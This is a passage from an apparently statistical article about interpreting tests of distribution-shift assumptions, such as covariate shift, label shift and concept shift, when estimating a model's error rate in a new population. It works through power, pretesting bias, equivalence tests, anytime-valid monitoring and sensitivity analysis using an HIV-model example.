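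If infection rates differ, at most one of the three conditions can therefore be true, so at least two of the three tests that did not reject failed to detect a false condition. One rejection in four tests could be due to chance, but that is very unlikely here because the error rate estimated from the validation sample is 24%, about nine standard errors above the 10% obtained by assuming equal infection rates.

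The contradiction disappears if each non-rejection is taken to be only about one risk estimate. The three borrowing estimates were 26%, 19% and 23%, and all could be close to the true risk even if the conditions behind them are false. An analyst could reasonably say that none of the three is clearly wrong, but could not use the p-values to describe how the two populations differ.

### How much a non-rejection should change a belief

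A non-rejection counts in favour of a shift condition to the extent that it is more likely when the condition holds than when it fails. For a 5% test, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 1 − power, so the strength of the evidence is

0.95 / (1 − power)

This ratio multiplies the odds that the condition holds, as against a stated violation.

| Power against the violation | Ratio | Probability of the condition, starting from 50% |
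|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 15% | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |

At the break-even bias, where power is 17%, the ratio is 1.14. If covariate shift and a break-even bias were equally likely before the test, a non-rejection would raise the probability of covariate shift from 50% to 53%. Ten such non-rejections from independent studies would multiply the odds by only 3.9, whereas a single non-rejection from a test on the pooled data would multiply them by about 8.

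The ratio depends on the violation, so an analyst can make a non-rejection look like strong evidence by choosing a large one. *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (Greenland, 2012) describes a lawsuit over whether gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, increases suicidal behaviour. An expert for the defence reported that the pooled trials had 80% power. That was the power to detect a risk 3.18 times as high as on placebo, and it assumed a placebo rate of 0.22%, taken from trials of all epilepsy drugs. The placebo rate in the gabapentin trials was 0.05%, or one person in 2,029. Greenland calculated that the power to detect a doubling of the risk was below 25% with the expert's placebo rate and below 10% with the trials' own. For the same data, the ratio therefore falls from 4.75 to less than 1.3 and less than 1.06, respectively.

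The ratio also discards information, because it uses only the fact that the test did not reject. A result with z = 1.9 and a result with z = 0 are both non-rejections, but they are very different evidence. An analyst who knows z can compare how well the two hypotheses fit it, using the likelihood ratio for no bias against a bias of k:

exp(k²/2 − k·z)

The p-value of 0.41 for covariate shift in the HIV study corresponds to z = −0.82, which is negative because the borrowing estimate was lower than the target-only estimate. The likelihood ratio for no bias against an upward break-even bias (k = 1) is 3.8. The ratio for no bias against a downward one (k = −1) is 0.73, so the data fit a bias of −5.4 points slightly better than no bias. The cruder ratio of 1.14 was the same for both directions, so it could not show this difference.

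The discrepancy can be much larger when power is high. Greenland constructs a trial in which 48 of 1,000 treated patients and 32 of 1,000 on placebo have an adverse event. The difference is not significant (p = 0.07), and the test has over 85% power to detect a doubling of the risk. The ratio would favour no effect by more than 6 to 1. But the observed risk is 1.5 times the placebo risk, which is proportionally closer to a doubling than to no change, and the likelihood ratio favours a doubling by 2.3 to 1. High power makes a non-rejection good evidence on average, but not when the result falls just short of significance.

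### Why not to compute power at the observed difference

Some analysts calculate power as if the observed difference were the true one, instead of choosing a violation. Statistical software often prints this "observed power". For covariate shift in the HIV study, setting k to the observed z of −0.82 gives a power of 13%.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that observed power adds no information to the p-value, which completely determines it. In a two-sided z-test at the 5% level, a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and any larger p-value gives less. Such a test therefore never produces a non-rejection with high observed power, the combination that would supposedly support the null hypothesis.

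If higher observed power is taken to mean stronger support for the condition being tested, it ranks non-rejections in the wrong order. In the HIV study, the p-value is 0.29 for concept shift in the features and 0.41 for covariate shift, so the data fit concept shift in the features less well. Yet its observed power is higher, about 18% compared with 13%, because a lower p-value gives higher observed power. Hoenig and Heisey call this reversal the power approach paradox.

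They argue that power at a chosen effect size can mislead in the same way. Suppose two analysts each find that the borrowing estimate is 5 points below the target-only estimate, but the standard error of this gap is 3 points for the first analyst and 5 points for the second. Neither test rejects the hypothesis of no bias, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.32. The first analyst has 92% power to detect a bias of 10 points, and the second has 52%. Judged by power, the first analyst has stronger support for no bias, even though the first analyst's data fit that hypothesis less well.

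Confidence intervals for the bias avoid this confusion. The first analyst's interval runs from −11 to +1 points and the second's from −15 to +5. The first is narrower and rules out more of the large biases, but it also lies almost entirely below zero. Hoenig and Heisey recommend reporting intervals for this reason, and conclude that a power calculation then adds nothing to the interpretation of the data. Greenland agrees, and suggests giving a p-value for any alternative of interest. In the HIV study, the p-value is about 0.86 for a bias of −5.4 points and 0.41 for no bias.

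Power calculations done after data collection can still be useful despite these objections. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues against extending the criticism of observed power to all such calculations. Those for the HIV study used the break-even bias, which comes from the two standard errors and the loss from being wrong, not the observed gap. They show what a test with 50 labelled cases could be expected to find. Low power calculated this way is a good reason to distrust a non-rejection, though Greenland's trial shows that high power is not enough to trust one.

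### How papers word a non-rejection

Qiu and colleagues are more careful about interpreting a failure to reject in the real HIV data than in one of their partly artificial datasets. With the HIV data, they say that failure to reject "should not be interpreted as strong evidence" for a condition. But they describe a p-value above 0.99 in the partly artificial dataset as "correctly indicating" that concept shift in the features may be plausible. That condition was true by construction, but a very high p-value can also occur when a condition is false.

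Hu and Lei use similarly restrained language for a dataset of noise measurements from 1,503 tests of aircraft wing sections. They split the data by the length of the wing section, removed that variable from the features, and tested the hypothesis of covariate shift between the two parts. The median p-values over repeated random splits of the data ranged from 0.09 to 0.51, depending on the classifier and other settings. They concluded there was "no strong evidence against" covariate shift, which accurately describes a failure to reject.

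When Hu and Lei split the same data by air speed instead, the test result depended on the classifier. The median p-values were 0.003 or less with a linear classifier and 0.29 to 0.50 with a neural network. They trusted the neural network more because it was better at telling the two groups apart by their features and so probably estimated the density ratio better. This is a sensible reason to discount the rejection, but it doesn't show that the test with the neural network had enough power to find a violation, so the two results together don't settle whether there was one.

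Zong, Ma and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data*, studied how long transplanted livers last in the United States. The source population was 4,509 patients with private insurance, and the target population was 3,131 patients covered by Medicaid or Medicare, the government insurance programmes. Label shift here means that patients whose transplants lasted equally long have the same mix of features in both groups. The features included the ages of donor and recipient, the severity of the liver disease and the length of the hospital stay.

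Existing tests could not handle patients who had dropped out or were still alive with a working transplant at the end of the study, so Zong and colleagues built a bootstrap test. It gave a p-value of 0.104, and they described this non-rejection as "supporting the validity" of label shift in their data.

The target sample is far larger than 50, so the test may well have had good power, but the main text doesn't report it. Without a power estimate, readers cannot tell which violations the test would have found. The p-value is also fairly low for a result presented as support. In a simple z-test, a p-value of 0.104 means the data are almost four times as likely under the best-fitting violation as under the null hypothesis. The bootstrap test is more complicated, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

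Background knowledge also gives a reason to doubt label shift. Zong and colleagues note that Medicaid and Medicare mainly cover people who are older, disabled or on lower incomes. If transplant recipients in the target population tend to be older than privately insured recipients whose transplants lasted just as long, label shift is false.

Zong and colleagues give better evidence for their method than the p-value. They had the real survival times for the target patients but hid them while fitting the model, then compared their estimates with those from the full target data. For five of the seven parameters, the estimates that assumed label shift were closer to the full-data estimates than those from the source patients alone. This shows that the assumption improved most of the estimates for these patients, although it does not prove label shift either.

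### What a non-rejection can rule out

A non-rejection can be strong evidence when a study is designed to detect a particular effect. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, collected 169 non-significant main results from 130 randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2021. For each result, they calculated the likelihood ratio for no effect against the effect the trial was designed to detect. The ratio favoured no effect in 91% of results, and was above 10 in 69% and above 100 in 52%.

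The p-values were a poor guide to which results were informative, as their rank correlation with the likelihood ratios was only 0.16. The confidence intervals were much better. In 39 results, the interval included both no effect and the planned effect, and the likelihood ratios ranged only from 0.2 to 6.2. The lowest ratio came from a trial of surgery before birth for a defect of the diaphragm. Survival was 1.27 times as high with surgery (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.63), and the planned effect was 1.36. The result was not significant, but the data were about 5 times as likely under the planned effect as under no effect.

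Most of these trials were informative because the researchers had chosen a sample size large enough to detect the effect. But an analyst with 50 labelled target cases has usually taken whatever labels were available. For covariate shift in the HIV study, the 95% interval for the bias runs from about −15 to +6 points. It includes zero and the break-even bias in both directions, so this result is more like the 39 uninformative ones than the others.

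Even so, the interval excludes some biases. If the borrowing estimate had a downward bias of 20 points, the test would have rejected covariate shift about 96% of the time, and the likelihood ratio for no bias over such a bias is more than 40 to 1. An upward bias of 10 points is also hard to reconcile with the data. An analyst who mainly worries that the source population might be completely unsuitable can take some reassurance from this.

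The rejection of concept shift in the labels shows that 50 cases can be enough to expose a serious error. According to the validation sample, that borrowing estimate was about 14 points too low. The test had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a bias of that size, so it could easily have missed the bias with another sample of 50 people. To claim that the remaining bias is small enough to ignore, an analyst needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the bias is large enough to be harmful.

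## Choosing an estimate after a test, and stronger evidence for a shift condition

Analysts who have both a target-only estimate and a borrowing estimate often let a test choose between them. If the test rejects the shift condition, they report the target-only estimate with its confidence interval. Otherwise, they report the borrowing estimate with its shorter interval. Statisticians call this pretesting. The reported interval does not account for biases that the test missed, so a nominal 95% interval may contain the true risk much less than 95% of the time.

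The problem can be large with standard errors like those for covariate shift in the HIV study, 0.060 and 0.026. If the analyst uses a 5% test and the estimates are normally distributed, the reported interval contains the true risk 92% of the time when the borrowing estimate has no bias. Coverage falls to 52% at the break-even bias of 5.4 percentage points and reaches its minimum, about 38%, at 8 points. It rises to 83% at 16 points, because the test then usually rejects and the analyst reports the target-only interval.

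Coverage can fall further when borrowing shortens the interval more. For concept shift in the labels, the standard errors are 0.060 without borrowing and 0.010 with it, and a bias of 4 points reduces coverage to 9%. This bias is four times the borrowing estimate's standard error, so the borrowing interval nearly always excludes the true risk. But the bias is only 0.7 times the standard error of the gap between the two estimates, so the test detects it about one time in ten.

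In *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size*, Guggenberger (2010) proved an extreme version of this result for panel data, which follow the same people over time. As in Hausman's wage study, the analyst uses a pretest to choose between a safe method and a more precise one, then uses the chosen method to test a hypothesis about the effect of interest. This two-stage procedure has an asymptotic size of 1, which means that for some values of the unknown quantities it rejects a true hypothesis almost every time in large samples, although the analyst intended a rate of 5%.

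Guggenberger attributes this mainly to the pretest's poor power and recommends using the safe method without a pretest. *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size* (2009) reaches the same conclusion for instrumental variables, where economists also use Hausman tests.

*The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data* (Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione, 2014) calculates the effect in smaller samples. In one example with 100 people and three time points, a 5% pretest reduced the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 75% for the least favourable violation. Raising the level of the pretest to 50% brought coverage much closer to 95%. In the HIV example, the same change would raise the lowest coverage from 38% to about 77%. But the analyst would then discard the source data half the time even when covariate shift held.

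### When passing a test adds bias

An efficient borrowing estimate is uncorrelated with the gap between the two estimates, so in large samples its average error is the same whether or not a Hausman test rejects. The test does distort the target-only estimate. If covariate shift holds and the test rejects by chance, it is usually because the 50 target cases were unrepresentative. With the HIV standard errors, the target-only interval would then contain the true risk only about 41% of the time.

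In other settings, the analyst's estimate is correlated with the test result, so keeping only the samples that pass adds further bias. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) studies this problem in difference-in-differences, a method that estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change over time in places that adopted the policy with the change in places that did not. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually test whether the two groups had the same trend before the policy began.

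Roth found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted such trends, and could analyse 12 of them in detail. For each one, Roth calculated what would happen if the groups had a steady difference in trends that the usual test would detect half the time. In the worst case, a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. In most cases, the bias was larger among samples that passed the test than among all samples, by up to 48% for the average effect over all later periods and up to 103% for the effect in the first period.

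To see why, suppose a policy has no effect, but the groups already have different trends. The estimate for the period before the policy averages −1.96 standard errors, and the estimate for the period after it averages +1.96. The test rejects about half the time. Among samples that pass, the earlier estimate averages 0.8 standard errors higher than it does across all samples. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the later estimate averages 0.4 standard errors higher, which raises the bias from 1.96 standard errors to 2.36.

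This extra bias can cancel the benefit of screening studies with a test. Suppose half of all studies have a harmful difference in trends, the test detects it half the time, and journals publish only the studies that pass. The share of biased studies is then 34% among published studies, down from 50% among all studies. If passing the test makes the bias in those biased studies 48% larger, the average bias across published studies is about the same as it would be without screening.

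### Weighting the two estimates

A pretest switches abruptly from one estimate to the other, so a tiny change in the data can move the reported error rate by several points. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, propose an estimate that moves gradually between the two. They compare each method with an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows a limit on the size of the bias and makes the best use of it. Their optimally adaptive estimate keeps its mean squared error as close as possible to the oracle's, in percentage terms, for every size of bias.

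That estimate has no simple formula, but a method called soft thresholding comes close to it:

1. Compute the gap between the borrowing and target-only estimates in standard errors, as in the Hausman test.
2. If the gap is smaller than a threshold λ, report the borrowing estimate.
3. If the gap is larger, start from the target-only estimate and move λ standard errors of the gap towards the borrowing estimate.

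When the borrowing estimate is efficient, the threshold is approximately

λ = 0.45 − 0.24 × ln(SE2²/SE1²)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of how newspapers affected turnout in US presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. A precise but possibly biased method estimated that an additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A safer method estimated 0.43 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The gap is 1.75 standard errors, so a 5% pretest does not reject and keeps the precise estimate, which is 0.24 points after a small adjustment to make it fully efficient. Soft thresholding with a threshold of 0.64 gives 0.36 points.

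In this example, the pretest's mean squared error can be 87% higher than that of the safer estimate. (This figure is from the paper's table. The text gives 75%, but a direct calculation agrees with the table.) Soft thresholding can be at most 25% worse than the safer estimate, and is about 40% better if there is no bias.

The next table shows the same calculation for covariate shift in the HIV study, where λ is 0.85. It gives each method's typical error in percentage points.

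| Bias of the borrowing estimate | Target-only | Always borrowing | Pretest | Soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 10.8 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| 16.2 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Very large | 6.0 | No limit | 6.0 | 7.6 |

Soft thresholding is more accurate than the pretest until the bias reaches about 18 points, but it does not help in every sample. The observed gap for covariate shift was 0.82 standard errors, just below the threshold, so the method would give the borrowing estimate of 19%. The target-only estimate and the validation result were both 24%.

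The method does worse for concept shift in the labels. The borrowing estimate was 10%, and its standard error was a sixth of the target-only estimate's. The threshold is therefore higher, about 1.3, and soft thresholding gives 16%. A pretest would have rejected the condition, leaving the target-only estimate of 24%.

Armstrong and colleagues warn about cases like this, in which one estimate is far more precise than the other. The method gives the precise estimate a lot of weight, because ignoring it would make the error much larger than necessary if it had no bias. They suggest limiting the worst-case mean squared error, for example to 50% above that of the safer estimate. With that limit, soft thresholding would give about 20% in the HIV study.

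A confidence interval with 95% coverage at every size of bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the target-only interval, even when the bias is zero, so adaptive weighting cannot shorten it much either. In the newspaper example, an interval centred on the soft-thresholding estimate, with the same length as the safer method's interval, has at least 93% coverage, compared with 67% after a pretest. Its advantage over the safer method's interval is a more accurate centre.

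### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an ordinary test is that the bias is zero, so a shortage of data makes the test less likely to reject the shift condition. An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The analyst chooses a margin, the smallest bias that would matter, and the null hypothesis is that the bias is at least that large in either direction. Rejecting it is evidence that the bias is smaller than the margin, and a shortage of data makes rejection less likely.

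The standard method uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the bias could be +5 or more, and the other whether it could be −5 or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies between −5 and +5.

For covariate shift in the HIV study, that interval runs from about −13 to +4 points, so the data do not show that the bias is below 5 points. No estimate from these 50 labelled cases could have shown it, because the interval extends 8.9 points on each side of the estimate and is too wide to fit within the 5-point margin.

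The number of labels needed follows from the standard error of the gap. If the true bias is zero, each of the two tests can fail 10% of the time for an overall power of 80%. The margin must then be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors:

standard error = 0.05/2.93 = 0.0171

With 50 labelled cases, the standard error is 0.054, which is about 3.2 times too large. The analyst therefore needs about 500 cases, ten times as many, provided the source sample grows in proportion. If the true bias is 2 points, which is well within the margin, 500 cases give only 54% power. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,000 cases.

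With 500 labelled cases, the target-only interval would extend 3.7 points each way, while a borrowing interval that allowed for any bias up to the 5-point margin would extend about 6.4. Equivalence testing is more useful when the analyst can reuse the evidence to justify borrowing in later months, for example when the hospital has no new labels. The analyst then has to assume that the bias does not grow.

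The confidence interval for the bias provides the same information and lets readers apply the margin that suits their needs. The HIV interval shows that the data could support a margin of about 14 points but not one of 5 or 10. Anyone who wants a formal test, however, should choose the margin before seeing the data.

The analyst has to base the margin on how the estimate will be used, such as the size of error that would change a decision about the model. The break-even bias cannot serve as the margin for this method, because it equals one standard error of the gap and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way. The interval would never fit within that margin, however many cases the analyst labelled.

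A margin also prevents analysts from discarding useful source data because of a trivial difference. Suppose the true bias is 0.5 percentage points and the analyst has 50,000 labelled cases. The standard error of the gap is then about 0.17 points, and an ordinary 5% test rejects covariate shift 83% of the time. The 90% interval for the bias would typically run from about 0.2 to 0.8 points, far inside a 5-point margin.

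An equivalence test of the bias, like the Hausman test, concerns only one average risk, so opposite changes can cancel out. An analyst who needs accurate results for particular groups has to set a margin and find enough labelled cases for each group.

### Evidence that accumulates as labels arrive

Target labels often arrive one at a time, and an analyst may want to stop collecting them as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data raises the chance of at least one false rejection to about 19%. Anytime-valid methods keep that chance below 5% however often the analyst tests.

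Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, considers a practitioner who already has a proposed correction, perhaps from expert knowledge or an earlier pilot study. In the source population used earlier, half the people are sick. The rate is 80% among people with the symptom and 20% among people without it. Suppose an expert says that prevalence in the target is 80%. Under label shift, the chance of illness in the target would then be 94% with the symptom and 50% without it.

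For each new labelled patient, the analyst divides the probability of the outcome under the corrected prediction by its probability under the source prediction:

| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| Without the symptom | 2.50 | 0.63 |

The analyst multiplies these ratios together as patients arrive. If the source predictions are right, each ratio averages 1 (for patients with the symptom, 0.80 × 1.18 + 0.20 × 0.29 ≈ 1). By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. If the expert's correction is right, the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.13 per patient, so the product takes roughly 24 patients to reach 20.

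Passing 20 is evidence that the corrected predictions are better than the source predictions. It is also evidence against covariate shift if the source model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted chances match the true ones in the source. The calculation assumes that the analyst fixed the correction before seeing any of these outcomes.

A rejection does not show that prevalence is 80%. If label shift holds and the true prevalence is 70%, the product still tends to grow, though it takes about 90 patients to reach 20. At 65%, it tends to shrink, even though prevalence has risen from 50%. Choi therefore describes a rejection as support for the correction, not as an estimate of the shift.

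The result does not confirm label shift either. Suppose the chance of illness is again 94% with the symptom and 50% without it, but only 20% of the target population has the symptom. Then 32% of sick people have the symptom, compared with 80% in the source, so label shift does not hold. The product still reaches 20 after about 15 patients, because the ratios depend on the chance of illness given the symptom, not on how common the symptom is.

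*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a companion method for checking corrections for covariate shift. The method takes fixed weights for the source cases and checks whether the weighted source has nearly the same features as the target. The analyst chooses the features that matter and a tolerance for each. If 80% of the weighted source has the symptom and the tolerance is 3 percentage points, the analyst observes unlabelled target patients until every plausible value for their symptom rate lies between 77% and 83%.

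This is an equivalence test that permits continuous monitoring. If any chosen feature is out of tolerance, the chance of ever confirming the weights is at most the level the analyst set. If the source averages are uncertain, the limits must be narrower. Because the method needs no labels, it can use large samples. For a single yes-or-no feature and 5,000 patients, even a conservative interval for one look at the data extends less than 2 percentage points each way, and an interval for continuous monitoring is somewhat wider. But the method assumes covariate shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

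*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. At each step, the method trains a model on the new labelled cases, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and compares the predictions with those from datasets simulated under the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, each dataset in the comparison is equally likely to be the real one, so the bet is again fair even when the model predicts badly.

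The comparison can only show that something in the joint distribution differs from the null hypothesis. To say what differs, Tenzer and colleagues assume a shift condition. Under label shift, P(X | Y) is fixed, so they attribute any difference to P(Y). If P(X) is fixed, they attribute it to P(Y | X). Suppose an analyst assumes label shift, but a harmless infection has given many healthy people the symptom. The analyst may conclude from the test that the disease has become more common when its prevalence has not changed. The assumption that P(X) is fixed is easier to check, because the unlabelled cases can reveal whether the features have changed.

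All methods that use labels as they arrive also need those labels to be representative. A hospital may learn quickly about patients whose disease progresses fast and much later about the rest. Doctors may also order the decisive test only for patients they consider at risk. Ulichney and Coston note that labels hidden in this way can make P(Y | X) appear to change when it has not.

### Sensitivity analysis

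A sensitivity analysis measures how far a shift condition can fail before the analyst's conclusion changes. It is useful even after a test has rejected the condition. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of recent econometrics, notes that researchers may still learn something about an effect when parallel trends fail, especially if the violation is small.

Suppose a health authority will use the HIV model if its error rate in the target is below 30%. Under covariate shift, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 14% to 25%, which supports using the model. If the borrowing estimate is 5 points too low, the upper end moves to 30%, and the interval no longer supports using it. The breakdown value of a conclusion is the size of violation at which it fails, here 5 points. The 95% interval for the bias extends to −15 points, so the data do not rule out a violation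 that large.

An analyst without any target labels can do a similar calculation by limiting how much P(Y | X) may change. Suppose 80% of the target population has the symptom in the earlier example. Under covariate shift, 68% of the population is sick, and the rule that classifies people as sick only if they have the symptom has an error rate of 20%. If the odds of illness at each symptom status could instead be anywhere from half to twice those in the source, the chance of illness would lie between 67% and 89% with the symptom, and between 11% and 33% without it. Prevalence could then range from 56% to 78%, and the rule's error rate from 11% to 33%.

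If the analyst needs the error rate to be below 30%, the breakdown value is a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.7. Judging whether such a change is plausible requires knowledge of the two populations. An analyst with labelled data from several earlier hospitals could check how much the odds for similar patients differed among them. If the odds often differed by a factor of two, the conclusion would be fragile.

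Rambachan and Roth developed a method on this principle for difference-in-differences, which Roth recommends as an alternative to pretesting. The method assumes that the difference in trends after a policy is not too far from the difference before it, and allows for uncertainty about the earlier difference. Researchers can then report how large the later difference would have to be to overturn their result. *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata*, a tutorial, applies the method to the expansion of Medicaid, which raised insurance coverage by about 6 percentage points according to a simple comparison, to find how large a departure from parallel trends would make the confidence interval include zero.

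### Measuring the size of a shift

An analyst with labelled target data can try to measure the actual violation instead of choosing a hypothetical one. The divergences in DetectShift do this, but they can be infinite when the target contains cases that never occur in the source. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses measures that remain finite in many such cases. They are based on optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another by moving probability between values with as little total movement as possible.

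The first measure is the cost of turning the source features into the target features. The solution also matches source cases with target cases that have similar features. The second measure is the average difference between the outcome distributions of the matched cases, which Chen and Xia use as their measure of concept shift. They prove that the two measures limit the change in a model's average loss:

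target risk ≤ source risk + a × feature shift + b × concept shift

The result requires a limit on how fast the model's loss can change with the features (the constant a) and with the outcome (the constant b). Unlike most earlier results of this kind, it applies to numerical outcomes and to outcomes that the features do not fully determine.

The table gives the measures for the earlier source population and two of its targets, without the smoothing term that Chen and Xia add to make the matching unique. A difference in symptom status counts as a distance of 1, so both constants equal 1 for the symptom rule.

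| | Covariate shift | Concept shift in the features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | 0.30 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Upper limit on the rule's error rate | 68% | 30% |
| Actual error rate | 20% | 30% |

The limit is exact in the second column and nearly useless in the first. The first column also has a positive value for concept shift, even though the chance of illness given the symptom is the same as in the source. The share of people with the symptom rises from 50% to 80%, so 30% of the source population are people without the symptom who are matched with target members who have it. Their chances of illness differ by 60 percentage points, which contributes 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. A positive value on this measure is therefore not evidence against covariate shift.

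Chen and Xia provide estimators for both measures and prove that the estimates approach the true values as the samples grow. Measuring concept shift still requires target labels, and with only 50, an analyst would need to know how uncertain the estimate is before using it to limit the risk.

### Tests that guarantee low error

In testable learning with distribution shift, a framework introduced by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan in 2023, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. If the data pass its test, the algorithm produces a classifier, which must with high probability have a low error rate in the target. Otherwise, it declines to produce one. To prevent the algorithm from always declining, the framework also requires it to produce a classifier with high probability when the features have the same distribution in both populations.

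Suppose, for example, an analyst knows that everyone with a body temperature above some threshold is ill, that everyone below it is healthy, and that the threshold is the same in both populations. In the source data, the warmest healthy patient has a temperature of 37.8 °C and the coolest ill patient 38.0 °C. The threshold must lie between them, so a classifier that uses 37.9 °C can be wrong only for patients in that range. The analyst uses unlabelled target data to estimate the share of patients in the range. If the true share is 1%, the classifier's error rate in the target population is at most 1%, however the other patients' temperatures are distributed.

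Passing this test provides a guarantee because the assumptions leave so few possible mistakes. With many features, a range of this kind is much harder to find and check. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several types of classifier, including those with a flat boundary between classes. They assume that the source features follow a known distribution, such as the normal distribution, but make no such assumption about the target features.

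The framework needs an assumption about the labels. In the simplest version, some classifier of the chosen type is right for everyone in both populations. In the more general version, the guaranteed error rate also depends on the lowest error that a single classifier of that type can achieve in both populations at once. This error is large if the features leave much doubt about the outcome, as they do in the HIV study, or if the relation between features and outcome has changed. Unlabelled target data cannot reveal such a change. If illness in the target began at 37.5 °C instead, the test would give the same result, but the classifier would be wrong for every patient between 37.5 and 37.9 °C.
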